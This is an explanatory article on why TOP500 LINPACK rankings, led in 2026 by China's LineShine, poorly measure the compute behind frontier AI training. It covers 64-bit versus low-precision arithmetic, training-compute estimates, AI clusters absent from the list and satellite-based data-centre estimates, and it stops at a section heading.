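# Why supercomputer rankings are a poor measure of the computing power behind frontier AI

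## What does a supercomputer ranking measure, and what does training an AI model need?

The TOP500 lists the world's fastest supercomputers. Its editors have published it since 1993, now every June and November, and rank the machines by how quickly they solve a very large system of linear equations in the LINPACK test. LineShine, a machine at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, China, was first again in the November 2026 edition, with a speed of 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 billion billion arithmetic operations a second (TOP500, 2026). LineShine has no graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that many AI companies use to train their models. Is first place evidence that a machine's owner, or its country, has the computing power to build the most capable AI systems?

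When LineShine first appeared in June, The Express Tribune (2026) reported that experts thought the result might reflect China's wish for self-sufficiency in computing more than its standing in AI. Their doubts were sound, mostly for reasons unrelated to China. LINPACK runs in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits of every number. Developers train AI models in 16-bit arithmetic or shorter, mostly on company machines that nobody submits to the list. The ranking also measures speed, while training runs are usually measured by the total amount of computation.

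### Work and speed

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers that the computer stores in a kind of scientific notation. A supercomputer's speed is measured in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s), and the computation used in a training run is measured in total FLOP. Converting one to the other requires knowing how long the machine ran. The two are easy to confuse because supercomputing news gives speeds in "exaflops", meaning 10^18 FLOP/s, while AI researchers write "FLOPs" for a total.

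The TOP500 gives two speeds for each machine. Rpeak is the machine's theoretical maximum in 64-bit arithmetic, based on its specifications. LineShine's listed peak is 2.736 exaflop/s, which works out to 128 operations per cycle for each of its 13,789,440 cores (processor units that run their own instructions) at 1.55 billion cycles a second. Rmax is the speed the machine reached on LINPACK, and it alone determines the ranking. LineShine's Rmax is about 80% of its peak.

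That percentage gave it first place. El Capitan, the machine at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States that led the list until June, would still be first if the list were ordered by theoretical peak. TOP500's *June 2026* (2026) gives its Rpeak as 2.821 exaflop/s, but its Rmax, the speed it reached on LINPACK, as 1.809, only 64% of that.

Jack Dongarra, who introduced the LINPACK benchmark and is one of the list's editors, described LineShine in June in *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026). The machine has 22,680 nodes, each in effect a separate computer with two 304-core processors. The other exascale machines on the list get most of their speed from GPUs or similar accelerators, but LineShine's designers built small matrix-multiplication units into every core of an ordinary central processor. Those units also work in 16-bit and 8-bit formats, and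 the designers intend the machine for AI as well as scientific simulation.

Developers train leading AI models on different machines, which are clusters of AI chips. An AI chip is a processor, such as a GPU or Google's TPU, optimised for multiplying matrices quickly at low precision, meaning with few bits per number. A cluster is a large number of these chips connected by a network fast enough for them to share one job.

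### How LINPACK works

In the LINPACK benchmark, a computer solves the equation Ax = b for the unknowns x, where A is a table of numbers (a matrix) with n rows and n columns, and b is a list of n numbers. The matrix is dense, meaning that hardly any entries are zero, so the program cannot skip any of the arithmetic. Most entrants use some version of *HPL* (Petitet, Whaley and colleagues, 2018), a free program that fills A and b with random numbers and then solves for x. The solution itself is not needed, since the purpose is to time the work.

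The next step, factorisation, takes nearly all of the time. It uses the elimination method that pupils learn at school. Take the two equations 4x + 3y = 11 and 2x + y = 5. Subtracting half of the first from the second removes x and leaves −0.5y = −0.5, so y = 1, and the first equation then gives x = 2. HPL does the same with millions of equations, one column after another, and records the multipliers (the "half" in this example). The result is two triangular matrices, L and U, whose product is A with its rows in a new order. The order changes because HPL swaps rows as it goes, so that it always divides by the largest entry available in the column. This precaution, called partial pivoting, stops rounding errors from growing.

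Once the program has L and U, solving for x takes little computation. It solves the equation with only one unknown, substitutes the result into the next equation, and continues through the triangle. It then checks its answer by calculating the residual, Ax − b. A run passes only if the residual is no larger than ordinary rounding would produce.

Clearing the first column during elimination changes about (n−1)² remaining entries, each by one multiplication and one subtraction, which makes about 2(n−1)² operations. The second column takes about 2(n−2)², and so on, for a total of roughly (2/3)n³. Substitution adds only about 2n², which is negligible for large n. The organisers use this same count for every entrant, whatever operations its hardware actually performed, and divide it by the time taken.

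The comparison is fair only if everyone does the same arithmetic. TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark* therefore rules out three shortcuts: matrix-multiplication algorithms that need fewer operations, such as Strassen's; solving at lower precision and then refining the answer; and imitating 64-bit arithmetic with integer operations. The first rule keeps the operation count valid. The other two matter more for AI because they exclude the main ways a chip built for low precision could use its strength on the benchmark.

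The list's data file, by Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026), gives n = 37,647,359 for LineShine's run. A matrix of that size has 1.4 quadrillion entries. At eight bytes each, they take up 11.3 petabytes of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory. The run required about two-thirds of n³ operations, or 3.6×10^22 FLOP. At 2.198 exaflop/s, that takes about four and a half hours, during which the machine drew about 42 megawatts.

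Filling the memory like this is deliberate, because a larger problem gives the processors more arithmetic to do for each number they fetch. The number of entries grows with n², while the work grows with n³. LineShine's run averaged about 25 million operations per entry. Few real programs do so much arithmetic on each piece of data. LineShine also came first on HPCG, a companion benchmark that depends far more on moving data, but TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) lists its speed there as 22 petaflop/s, one hundredth of its LINPACK result. A simulation of a human-scale brain on 18,432 of its nodes ran at 24.44 petaflop/s, Dongarra reports, which is about 1% of those nodes' 64-bit peak.

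A machine's Rmax is close to the best it can do in 64-bit arithmetic. The organisers say the benchmark does not capture a system's overall performance, "as no single number ever can".

### How much work training takes

A language model is a large mathematical function that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of one. Its behaviour depends on N adjustable numbers, called parameters, most of which are in matrices. Training runs D tokens of text through the model and adjusts the parameters to improve its predictions. Each training step uses a batch of many tokens.

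A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the model turns each token into a list of numbers and multiplies that list by a series of matrices to produce a prediction. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters requires about 2N operations per token.

The backward pass then calculates how the error in the prediction would change if each parameter were slightly larger or smaller. It goes through the layers in reverse and needs two matrix multiplications at each one. One gives the correction for that layer's parameters, and the other passes the error back to the layer before. Each takes as many operations as the forward multiplication, so the backward pass adds 4N operations per token. The last part of the step is the update, in which the training program slightly adjusts every parameter in the direction that reduces the error.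 This takes a few operations per parameter, but it happens only once per batch of thousands or millions of tokens, so it adds very little to the total.

The total is 6N operations per token. For training compute C, the total number of FLOP that goes into one model, this gives the rule

C ≈ 6ND.

The 6ND rule is an approximation, and it can be checked against the model in the 2017 paper *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer design behind today's language models. *Estimation*, the method notes of Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps the main public database of AI models, adds up that model's operations layer by layer and gets 7.0×10^18 FLOP. The model has about 213 million parameters and was trained on 7.5 billion tokens, so 6ND gives 9.6×10^18, more than a third too high. Almost all of the excess comes from the parameters in the tables that turn tokens into numbers,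 which the model looks up without multiplying. Without those parameters, the rule comes within 3% of the full count. These tables make up a much smaller share of large models. For very long texts, the rule gives too low a count because it leaves out the operations that compare tokens with one another, which grow with the length of the text.

Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which contains many parallel sub-networks ("experts") and sends each token through only a few of them. Unused parameters add no compute for that token, so N must count only the active parameters, meaning those used for each token. A model with 800 billion parameters that uses 100 billion of them per token needs about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 100 billion parameters.

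Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a useful example because Meta published the details. It is a dense model, so it uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameters by the tokens and then by six gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, which matches Meta's own figure. That is more than a thousand times the computation in LineShine's LINPACK run.

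Leading developers now publish much less, so the figures for 2026 are rough. Epoch AI names Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, as the largest known training run, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, though larger runs may have gone undisclosed. When a developer discloses neither a model's size nor the hardware used to train it, Epoch's method notes allow for an error of up to a factor of about 31 in either direction.

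A new leading model also doesn't always need a larger training run than the last. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that people tend to overestimate the compute behind the company's Claude models. He put most of those released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, at less than 10^26 FLOP each, and many at far less, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and learns from its successes. The 6ND rule alone would miss part of that stage, because the model also has to generate its attempts, which takes about 2N operations per token.

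"Most" allows exceptions. Replying to that post, the commentator Vladimir Nesov said Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well be above the line. He estimated perhaps 3×10^26 FLOP for Fable 5.0 and guessed 1.5×10^27 for the company's next big run. These are an outsider's estimates, and he had just lowered some of his earlier ones because of McCandlish's remark.

The table converts these totals into time on LineShine at its LINPACK speed.

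| Job | Work (FLOP) | Time at 2.198 exaflop/s |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer of 2017 | 7.0×10^18 | 3 seconds |
| LineShine's LINPACK run | 3.6×10^22 | 4.5 hours |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8×10^25 | 200 days |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | under 10^26 each | under 1.5 years |
| Grok 4 | about 5×10^26 | about 7 years |

The last column only converts units and doesn't forecast how long LineShine would take to train a model. LINPACK's operations are all 64-bit, while a total for training compute adds up operations in whatever formats the developer used, and Epoch counts a 16-bit operation the same as a 32-bit one. LineShine's theoretical peak is four times as high in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, and the gap is usually much wider on chips designed for AI. On the other hand, a training run seldom gets as close to its hardware's peak as LINPACK does.

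### From chips to training compute

There is a second way to arrive at a training total, which starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip at the precision used × utilisation × time.

Utilisation is the fraction of the peak that the run turns into useful work. Epoch illustrates the method with ImageGPT, an image model that OpenAI trained in 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training one version, iGPT-L, took roughly 2,500 V100-days (the number of V100 chips multiplied by the days they ran). The V100 is an Nvidia chip with a 16-bit peak of 125 teraflop/s (a teraflop/s is 10^12 FLOP/s). Epoch assumes a utilisation of 30%. Multiplying the V100-days by 86,400 seconds per day, the peak and the utilisation gives 8.1×10^21 FLOP. The weak point is the 30%, which is a guess from comparable models, though the 16-bit format is also an assumption. Epoch therefore prefers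 to count operations when it knows enough about the model.

The same formula applies to a LINPACK run. LineShine has 45,360 processors, each with a 64-bit peak of 60.3 teraflop/s, and it ran at 80% of that peak for four and a half hours. Multiplying these four numbers gives the run's total of 3.6×10^22 FLOP. Rmax is the product of the first three.

Very little of that product carries over to training a frontier model. The number of chips would carry over if the developer trained on the listed machine, but the leading companies mostly train on clusters that are not on the list. The 80% figure is specific to LINPACK, a problem whose size the operators chose to suit the machine. A ranking of speeds also leaves out time, although a developer can double a model's training compute by running the same cluster for twice as long. Only part of the second factor remains, the peak speed of the chips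 in the machines that owners chose to submit, in a number format that AI developers have largely given up for training.

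## Which machines are on the TOP500 list, and which are missing?

The TOP500 includes only machines whose owners choose to submit a LINPACK result, so even a very large machine can be missing. The five fastest machines in the November 2026 edition all belong to public institutions, and very few clusters owned by AI companies have ever appeared on the list.

### Why AI companies rarely submit

A good LINPACK result takes engineers' time as well as machine time. In ITPro's *Is the Top500 meaningless?*, a participant in one record attempt recalls that a one-line software change brought a new machine to just under an exaflop/s. The team rebuilt the machine the next day, tried again that night and passed one exaflop/s at about six in the morning.

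Running the benchmark takes chips away from other work. JUPITER, the German machine now in fifth place, ran for two hours and seven minutes to reach its exaflop/s (Lockwood, 2025, *SC'25 recap*). On a cluster of 200,000 chips, two hours would use up 400,000 chip-hours that could have gone to training or to paying customers, and engineers would have to tune the system first. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) lists this as one reason cloud companies stay away. Another reason is secrecy, because a published speed would let competitors estimate roughly how many chips a company has in one place. Companies sometimes write promotional posts about a new cluster instead, and are often vague about how many large systems they have.

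John D. Cook's *Colossus versus El Capitan* raises the possibility that a cluster may have plenty of chips but lack the network or stability to finish a benchmark run with a good result. Companies seldom explain why a machine is missing from the list, so its absence is weak evidence about its quality either way.

Microsoft is the main exception. In November 2023 it entered Eagle, a cluster of Nvidia H100 chips in its cloud, which took third place. Lockwood, who used to work at Microsoft, describes the entry as a demonstration of capability. But some public institutions stay off the list. The National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois boycotts it, according to The Next Platform's *Modest HPC Centers Drive Top500 Supercomputer Rankings This Time Around* (2025), though centres like this may run LINPACK privately to check that new equipment works.

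### China's withdrawal and return

Pilz and colleagues presume that Chinese owners stopped submitting their machines to the TOP500 to reduce scrutiny and avoid further US sanctions. In the late 2010s and early 2020s, announcements of Chinese supercomputers often led to such sanctions. The US government, concerned about military uses, put the manufacturers Sugon and Phytium and several national supercomputing centres on its Entity List, which restricts exports to them.

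Accounts differ on when China stopped submitting systems to the list, and on how completely. Pilz and colleagues say it submitted none from 2022 onwards. But China was evidently holding back its best machines by 2021, since the strongest AI-capable machine that they know of in June of that year was Sunway OceanLight, a Chinese system that never appeared on the list. In November 2025 The Next Platform described a narrower boycott, by China's national laboratories.

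China returned to first place in June 2026 with LineShine, the first China-based leader since Sunway TaihuLight in 2017, according to TOP500. LineShine took the lead because its owner decided to submit a result. The list is a poor record of Chinese supercomputing in the years before that, and a chart of national shares based on it would show a Chinese decline that may not have happened.

### The lowest turnover since 1993

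The November 2026 edition had only 27 new systems, or 5.4% of the list, according to *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese report on the announcement. That was the fewest since the list began, down from 45 a year earlier. The top ten did not change, and the fastest newcomer, a South Korean machine, entered at twelfth. The combined LINPACK speed of all 500 systems rose by 4.4% in six months, to 19.57 exaflop/s.

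The organisers' explanation was that growth had moved to "AI factories", large data centres for developing and running AI models. They also saw a move from "capability" systems, built to run one very large job, to "capacity" systems, which handle many jobs for many users.

Part of the slowdown is real. Missing submissions cannot explain all of it, because AI companies hardly submitted in earlier years either. In November 2025 Erich Strohmaier, one of the list's editors, said that growth had slowed tremendously and that the editors could not prove why. Lockwood points to the supply of chips. Nvidia's Blackwell generation had been shipping in volume for most of a year but was only starting to appear on the list, because the large AI companies' orders were filled first. JUPITER, the first Nvidia-based machine to reach an exaflop/s, used chips from a generation that was already three years old.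 AI companies therefore affect the ranking both by keeping their own clusters off it and by buying the chips that laboratories would have used for new entries. The Next Platform also mentions the laboratories' funding and upgrade cycles, which would produce some weak years even without an AI boom.

The TOP500 list includes many machines with AI chips, but it lacks the largest AI clusters. In June 2026, 277 of the 500 systems used GPUs or other accelerators, and 107 of those used Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026).

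### Counting the missing machines

Pilz and colleagues tried to find those clusters. They defined an AI supercomputer as a system of AI chips on one campus that, when it began operating, had at least 1% of the peak speed of the leading system. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", covering every 12-day window from January 2019 to March 2025. A language model extracted names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites, and the researchers checked the resulting list of about 2,500 possible machines by hand.

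The researchers also took machines from Epoch AI's model database and from the TOP500 itself. Where the TOP500 listed a machine's total accelerator cores, they divided that number by the cores per chip to get a chip count. Two Chinese-speaking analysts searched for systems in China. The resulting dataset covers about 500 AI supercomputers that began operating between 2019 and early 2025.

Even this search missed most of the world's AI computing power. Pilz and colleagues concluded that they had captured 10–20% of it, after comparing their chip counts with public estimates of chip production and company purchases. Coverage also varied widely by company. They found about 43% of the H100s that Meta said it owned, 5% of the estimated number at Google and none of Apple's. They identified a machine that the developer had used, or could plausibly have used, for about half of the 25 largest known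 training runs.

Companies' share of the computing power in the dataset rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, a change large enough to trust even with that caution. The true shift may be larger, because governments publish more about their machines than companies do. The table shows the fastest AI machine Pilz and colleagues knew of at several dates, with its place on the TOP500 at the time.

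| Date | Fastest known AI machine | Peak 16-bit speed (exaflop/s) | Place on the TOP500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019 | Summit, US government | 3.5 | First |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight, China | 6.0 | Absent |
| June 2022 | Frontier, US government | 14.4 | First |
| June 2024 | Meta GenAI 2024a | 24.3 | Absent |
| March 2025 | Colossus, xAI | 198 | Absent |

In 2019 and 2022, the top machine on the TOP500 was also the most powerful publicly known AI machine, even though the list used the wrong test for AI hardware. By March 2025, the top machine was El Capitan, which had 22% of the 16-bit peak speed of Colossus, xAI's cluster in Memphis, Tennessee.

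### A hypothetical entry for Colossus

That 22% compares speeds in 16-bit arithmetic. To isolate the effect of machines missing from the list, we have to compare speeds in the 64-bit arithmetic that LINPACK uses. Eagle is an H100 cluster with a LINPACK result, so we can use it to make a rough estimate.

Eagle reached 561.2 petaflop/s on LINPACK. Pilz and colleagues give its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as 2.9×10^19 FLOP/s. One H100 has an 8-bit peak of about 2×10^15 FLOP/s, so Eagle has between 14,400 and 14,900 H100s, allowing for rounding. At the lower count, each chip contributed about 39 teraflop/s to the LINPACK result.

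In March 2025 Colossus had about 200,000 chips, probably 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same 64-bit peak. At Eagle's speed per chip, the whole cluster would reach

561.2 petaflop/s × 200,000 / 14,400 ≈ 7.8 exaflop/s.

That is about three and a half times LineShine's winning speed, and 40% of the combined speed of all 500 machines on the November 2026 list.

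The 7.8 exaflop/s is best taken as an upper bound, because a real run would have been slower. Processors running LINPACK have to exchange parts of the matrix throughout the calculation, and xAI did not design its network for this test. xAI's machine also has 14 times as many chips as Eagle, which means many more components could fail during the run. JUPITER's result used all 5,884 of its nodes, and Lockwood notes that a large machine rarely has all of its nodes working at once.

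Colossus could have lost 70% of its estimated speed and still beaten the result LineShine posted more than a year later. The estimate uses 64-bit arithmetic throughout, so the difference comes entirely from Colossus's absence from the list.

At Eagle's speed per chip, a machine would need only about 74 H100s to match the slowest system on the November 2026 list, which ran at 2.857 petaflop/s. Matching the whole list's combined 19.57 exaflop/s would take about 500,000 H100s.

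### The largest AI sites in late 2026

For comparison, Epoch AI estimates that the world's deployed AI chips have the same total peak speed as more than 15 million H100s. According to 翁, who cites this estimate, five large American cloud companies controlled about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

H100-equivalents measure speed in the short number formats used for AI, while LINPACK uses 64-bit numbers. Nvidia's B200, for example, counts as about 2.5 H100-equivalents, although its 64-bit speed is similar to an H100's. So although 15 million is 30 times 500,000, the world's AI chips would not necessarily run LINPACK 30 times as fast as the TOP500.

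Epoch AI also tracks individual sites. On 18 November 2026 its data covered 96 of the largest, with 76 operating and 20 under construction, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026). The largest is Colossus 2, also in Tennessee, which belongs to Musk's company SpaceX. It has about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, more than twice the number of H100s needed to match the entire TOP500 on LINPACK.

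China is the clearest case of a country whose TOP500 rank doesn't match its AI capacity. It has the fastest machine on the list, but one of its largest AI data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has only about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates this share from satellite images and sales figures.

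Computers turn nearly all of their electricity into heat, so a building's cooling equipment limits how much power its computers can use. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each building's roof, estimated how much heat the units could remove, and converted this into electrical power for computing. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings. They left out the northern zone because its roofs had too few cooling towers for densely packed AI chips. The remaining four buildings had enough cooling to support 286 megawatts of computing equipment.

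Cottier and Bye concluded from the images that three of the four buildings were operating. One image showed what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower. Another had coloured "ghosts" around the fans, which indicate that the blades were moving when the satellite took the picture.

Satellite images don't show which chips are inside, so the chip count comes from estimates of Huawei's sales over time and the assumption that a chip starts work four months after its sale. This gives about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. With each 910C counted as roughly 0.76 H100-equivalents, the total is about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The site would then hold 11% of all the 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March, which is plausible for one of its largest data centres.

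Each step adds uncertainty, and the 90% confidence interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Even so, if the figure for Colossus 2 is right, Horinger has only 3% to 12% of the American site's computing power. A larger Chinese site could exist, but Cottier and Bye searched the main data-centre regions and found only two others that were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

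LineShine, the machine in first place, has a 16-bit peak of about 11 exaflop/s, the same as 11,000 H100s and four times its own 64-bit peak. It therefore has about a seventh of Horinger's capacity for AI work and 1% of Colossus 2's.

China's total AI computing power is much less certain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses demand to estimate a minimum of about 558,000 H100-equivalents, or 2.8 million if only a fifth of the fleet is in use at any time. The first figure looks too low for 2026, because Cottier and Bye cite sales of 907,000 Ascend 910C chips by the end of March, which alone would be about 690,000 H100-equivalents. Estimates of the country's data-centre capacity, for ordinary computing as well as AI, vary even more. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found published figures that differ by a factor of 15.

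### Measured speeds and estimated ones

No TOP500 entry is nearly that uncertain. Each Rmax comes from an actual run, and the editors have published results from the same basic test for 33 years. Kathy Yelick, a computer scientist at the University of California, called the list "an amazing historical record" in HPCwire's *ISC 2024 Takeaways* (2024), though she warned against using it to decide which machines to buy or how to design them.

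Figures for AI clusters seldom come from testing the whole machine. Pilz and colleagues mostly multiplied a reported number of chips by the manufacturer's peak speed, so their figures don't reflect the quality of a cluster's network. The reports can also be hard to interpret. Amazon, for example, described its clusters as having "more than 4,000" A100 chips, and some announcements are about machines that nobody has built yet. The researchers collected 825 entries but set aside 113 because the machines were still only planned and 92 because they might be duplicates.

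## How does number precision change a machine's speed?

An H100 has a peak speed of 67 teraflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic and 989 teraflop/s in 16-bit arithmetic. The ratio of 16-bit to 64-bit speed varies from 8, on a chip AMD designed for supercomputers, to about 1,800, on one of Nvidia's recent AI chips. A LINPACK ranking could therefore put AI clusters in the wrong order even if it included all of them.

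### How computers store numbers

The scientific notation of floating-point numbers uses powers of two instead of powers of ten. One bit holds the sign, a group of exponent bits gives the power of two, and the fraction bits hold the digits after the point. For most numbers the value is

(−1)^sign × 1.fraction × 2^exponent.

The number 6.5, for example, equals 1.625 × 2². In binary, 1.625 is 1.101. The computer doesn't store the leading 1, because nearly every number has it, so the fraction bits begin 101. Extra exponent bits allow larger and smaller numbers, while extra fraction bits put neighbouring values closer together.

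| Format | Sign bits | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Nearest value to π |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1 | 11 | 52 | 1.8×10^308 | 3.141592653589793 |
| FP32 | 1 | 8 | 23 | 3.4×10^38 | 3.1415927 |
| BF16 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3.4×10^38 | 3.140625 |
| FP16 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 3.140625 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 1 | 4 | 3 | 448 | 3.25 |
| FP8 (E5M2) | 1 | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 3 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |

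BF16, which Google developed for AI, has as many exponent bits as FP32 but a much shorter fraction. FP16 has finer steps than BF16 but a far smaller range. The two kinds of FP8, E4M3 and E5M2, differ in the same way, and their names give the number of exponent bits (E) and fraction, or mantissa, bits (M).

FP4 can represent only eight sizes of number: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. Developers make it usable by adding scale factors. Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes the company's version, NVFP4, in which every 16 neighbouring numbers share an 8-bit scale and the whole matrix shares a 32-bit one. Suppose the largest number in a block of 16 is 0.03. Dividing it by a scale of 0.005 gives 6, the top FP4 value. A neighbour of 0.012 becomes 2.4, which rounds to 2, and multiplying by the scale again gives 0.010. The block's scale adds only half a bit per number.

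### Why simulations need more digits than training

A physical simulation usually advances in many small time steps, each starting from the previous result, so rounding errors carry over. They can also grow suddenly when a program subtracts two nearly equal numbers. In FP32, 1000.001 − 1000 comes out as about 0.000977, an error of more than 2%, because neighbouring FP32 values near 1000 are about 0.00006 apart. The FP64 result is accurate to about ten digits.

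Some systems of linear equations magnify errors too. Mathematicians measure this with the condition number, the ratio between the most and the least that a matrix can stretch a vector. As a rule of thumb, the answer loses one decimal digit of accuracy for every factor of ten in the condition number. With a condition number of a million, about one of FP32's seven digits is still accurate, compared with about ten digits in FP64. Świrydowicz, Malaya and colleagues (2026) write in *FP64 Performance and the Limits of Ozaki Emulation on HPC Systems* that even FP64 results are untrustworthy at 10^17.

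Training tolerates rounding better because its calculations are already approximate. The backward pass computes corrections, together called the gradient, from one batch of text, and another batch would have given somewhat different ones. Rounding adds a little more noise. The next step computes a new gradient from the current parameters, so it can correct small errors from earlier steps.

This works only if the rounding errors have no consistent direction. Developers therefore often use stochastic rounding for gradients. A value of 2.25, which lies between the FP4 values 2 and 3, becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, so the average is still 2.25.

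Addition needs more precision than multiplication. The next BF16 value above 1 is about 1.008, so if a training program kept a parameter in BF16 at 1 and added 0.001, the result would round back to 1. After a thousand such additions, the parameter would still be 1. Developers usually avoid this problem by keeping a master copy of the parameters in FP32. Nvidia's matrix units likewise multiply low-precision numbers but add up the products in FP32.

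### Why shorter numbers are faster

To multiply two numbers by hand, you multiply every digit of one by every digit of the other. A simple hardware multiplier does the same with bits. An FP64 number has 53 significant bits, counting the leading 1, so one multiplication requires multiplying 53² = 2,809 pairs of bits. BF16 requires 64, FP8 in its E4M3 form 16, and FP4 only four. The exponents only have to be added. Real circuits use more efficient layouts, but a chip designer can still fit many short multipliers into the space of one FP64 multiplier.

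Shorter numbers also take up less memory and less of the chip's wiring. An FP64 number takes up eight bytes and a BF16 number takes up two, so the same memory can deliver four times as many BF16 numbers per second.

Most of the remaining gain comes from dedicated matrix units, which Nvidia calls tensor cores. Each unit multiplies two small blocks of numbers with one instruction, so it can use each number several times after fetching it once. Pilz and colleagues note that speeds in different formats rose roughly together until chipmakers added matrix units for low precision.

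Space on a chip is limited, so low-precision units leave less room for 64-bit ones. According to heise online's *AMD sacrifices classic computing power for AI in the Instinct MI350X/MI355X*, AMD reduced the large multipliers in its MI350X and MI355X chips, which halved their FP64 matrix speed compared with the previous generation, and added support for 6-bit and 4-bit formats.

### Peak speeds by format

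The table lists each chip's peak speed in teraflop/s, taken from the manufacturer's specifications. The FP64 column shows the speed of the chip's matrix units if they support that format. Nvidia publishes B200 and B300 figures for a board of eight chips, so the table shows one-eighth of those totals.

| Chip | Launch | FP64 | 16-bit | FP8 | FP4 | 16-bit ÷ FP64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 2017 | 7.8 | 125 | – | – | 16 |
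| Nvidia A100 | 2020 | 19.5 | 312 | – | – | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2022 | 67 | 989 | 1,979 | – | 15 |
| AMD MI300A | 2023 | 122.6 | 981 | 1,961 | – | 8 |
| Nvidia B200 | 2024 | 37 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 61 |
| Nvidia B300 | 2025 | 1.25 | 2,250 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 1,800 |
| AMD MI355X | 2025 | 78.6 | 2,517 | 5,033 | 10,066 | 32 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 4,000 | 17,500 | 35,000 | 121 |

These are all "dense" speeds. Manufacturers often advertise "sparse" speeds, which assume that the developer has set some of the numbers in a matrix, typically two in every four, to zero so that the chip can skip them. That usually doubles the figure. Nvidia's H100 data sheet, for example, lists 1,979 teraflop/s for BF16 with an asterisk, and *H100*, the University of Tübingen's guide for users of its cluster, explains that the dense speed is half that. For FP4, the sparse figure is only 33% higher on the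 B300 and 43% higher on Rubin.

Comparing one chip's dense speed with another's sparse speed can make a small gain look like a doubling. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* gives 8-bit speeds of 4.5 petaflop/s for the B200 and 10 for the B300. But Lockwood lists 10 as the sparse speed of the fastest B300 version and 5 as its dense speed, so the real gain is about 11%.

For three generations, from the V100 to the H100, Nvidia's 16-bit speed stayed at about 15 or 16 times its FP64 speed, so LINPACK was a fair guide to the relative peak AI speed of machines using those chips. The next-generation B200 is more than twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, but has only a little over half its FP64 speed. That FP64 comparison includes the H100's matrix units, which LINPACK can use; without them, the two chips have similar FP64 speeds. The B300 has less than 2% of the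 H100's FP64 speed, because Nvidia used the chip space to make it 50% faster than the B200 in FP4.

A company that replaced every H100 in its cluster with a B300 would therefore more than double its 16-bit speed but cut its 64-bit peak by a factor of about 54. Matching the slowest machine on the TOP500 would take about 74 H100s but almost 2,300 B300s, even if the B300s ran LINPACK at their full theoretical speed.

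A site with the AI capacity of Colossus 2, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, would need roughly 480,000 B300s if it contained only those chips. Its 64-bit peak would be 0.6 exaflop/s, just over a quarter of LineShine's LINPACK result, although its 16-bit speed would be about a hundred times LineShine's.

FP64 speed doesn't fall with every new AI chip. Nvidia's Rubin brings it back up to 33 teraflop/s, about half the H100's level, while running four times as fast as the H100 at 16-bit precision and almost nine times as fast at FP8. AMD has begun to offer separate chips for AI and scientific work. Its AI chip, the MI455X, has an FP64 speed of only 5 teraflop/s, while the scientific chip, the MI430X, due in 2027, keeps a high FP64 speed, as Świrydowicz and colleagues at AMD describe.

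### Similar LINPACK scores, different AI speeds

The effect was already large before the B300. On the TOP500, Microsoft's Eagle runs LINPACK at 5.6×10^17 FLOP/s and Japan's Fugaku at 4.4×10^17, which makes Eagle about 1.3 times as fast. In 8-bit arithmetic, Pilz and colleagues put Eagle's peak at 2.9×10^19 FLOP/s and Fugaku's at 4.3×10^18, a ratio of 6.7.

Fugaku has no GPUs or other chips designed for low precision. Its peak 8-bit speed is about ten times its LINPACK speed, while for Eagle the ratio is 52. Comparing the two machines by LINPACK therefore underestimates Eagle's advantage in 8-bit work by a factor of about five.

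LineShine ranks ahead of El Capitan at the top of the LINPACK list, but El Capitan is about four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which matters more for AI. Its 16-bit peak is about 44 exaflop/s, compared with about 11 for LineShine. LineShine's 16-bit peak is only four times its 64-bit peak. El Capitan uses the MI300A, for which the ratio is eight when the matrix units do the 64-bit work.

### How developers moved to 16, 8 and 4 bits

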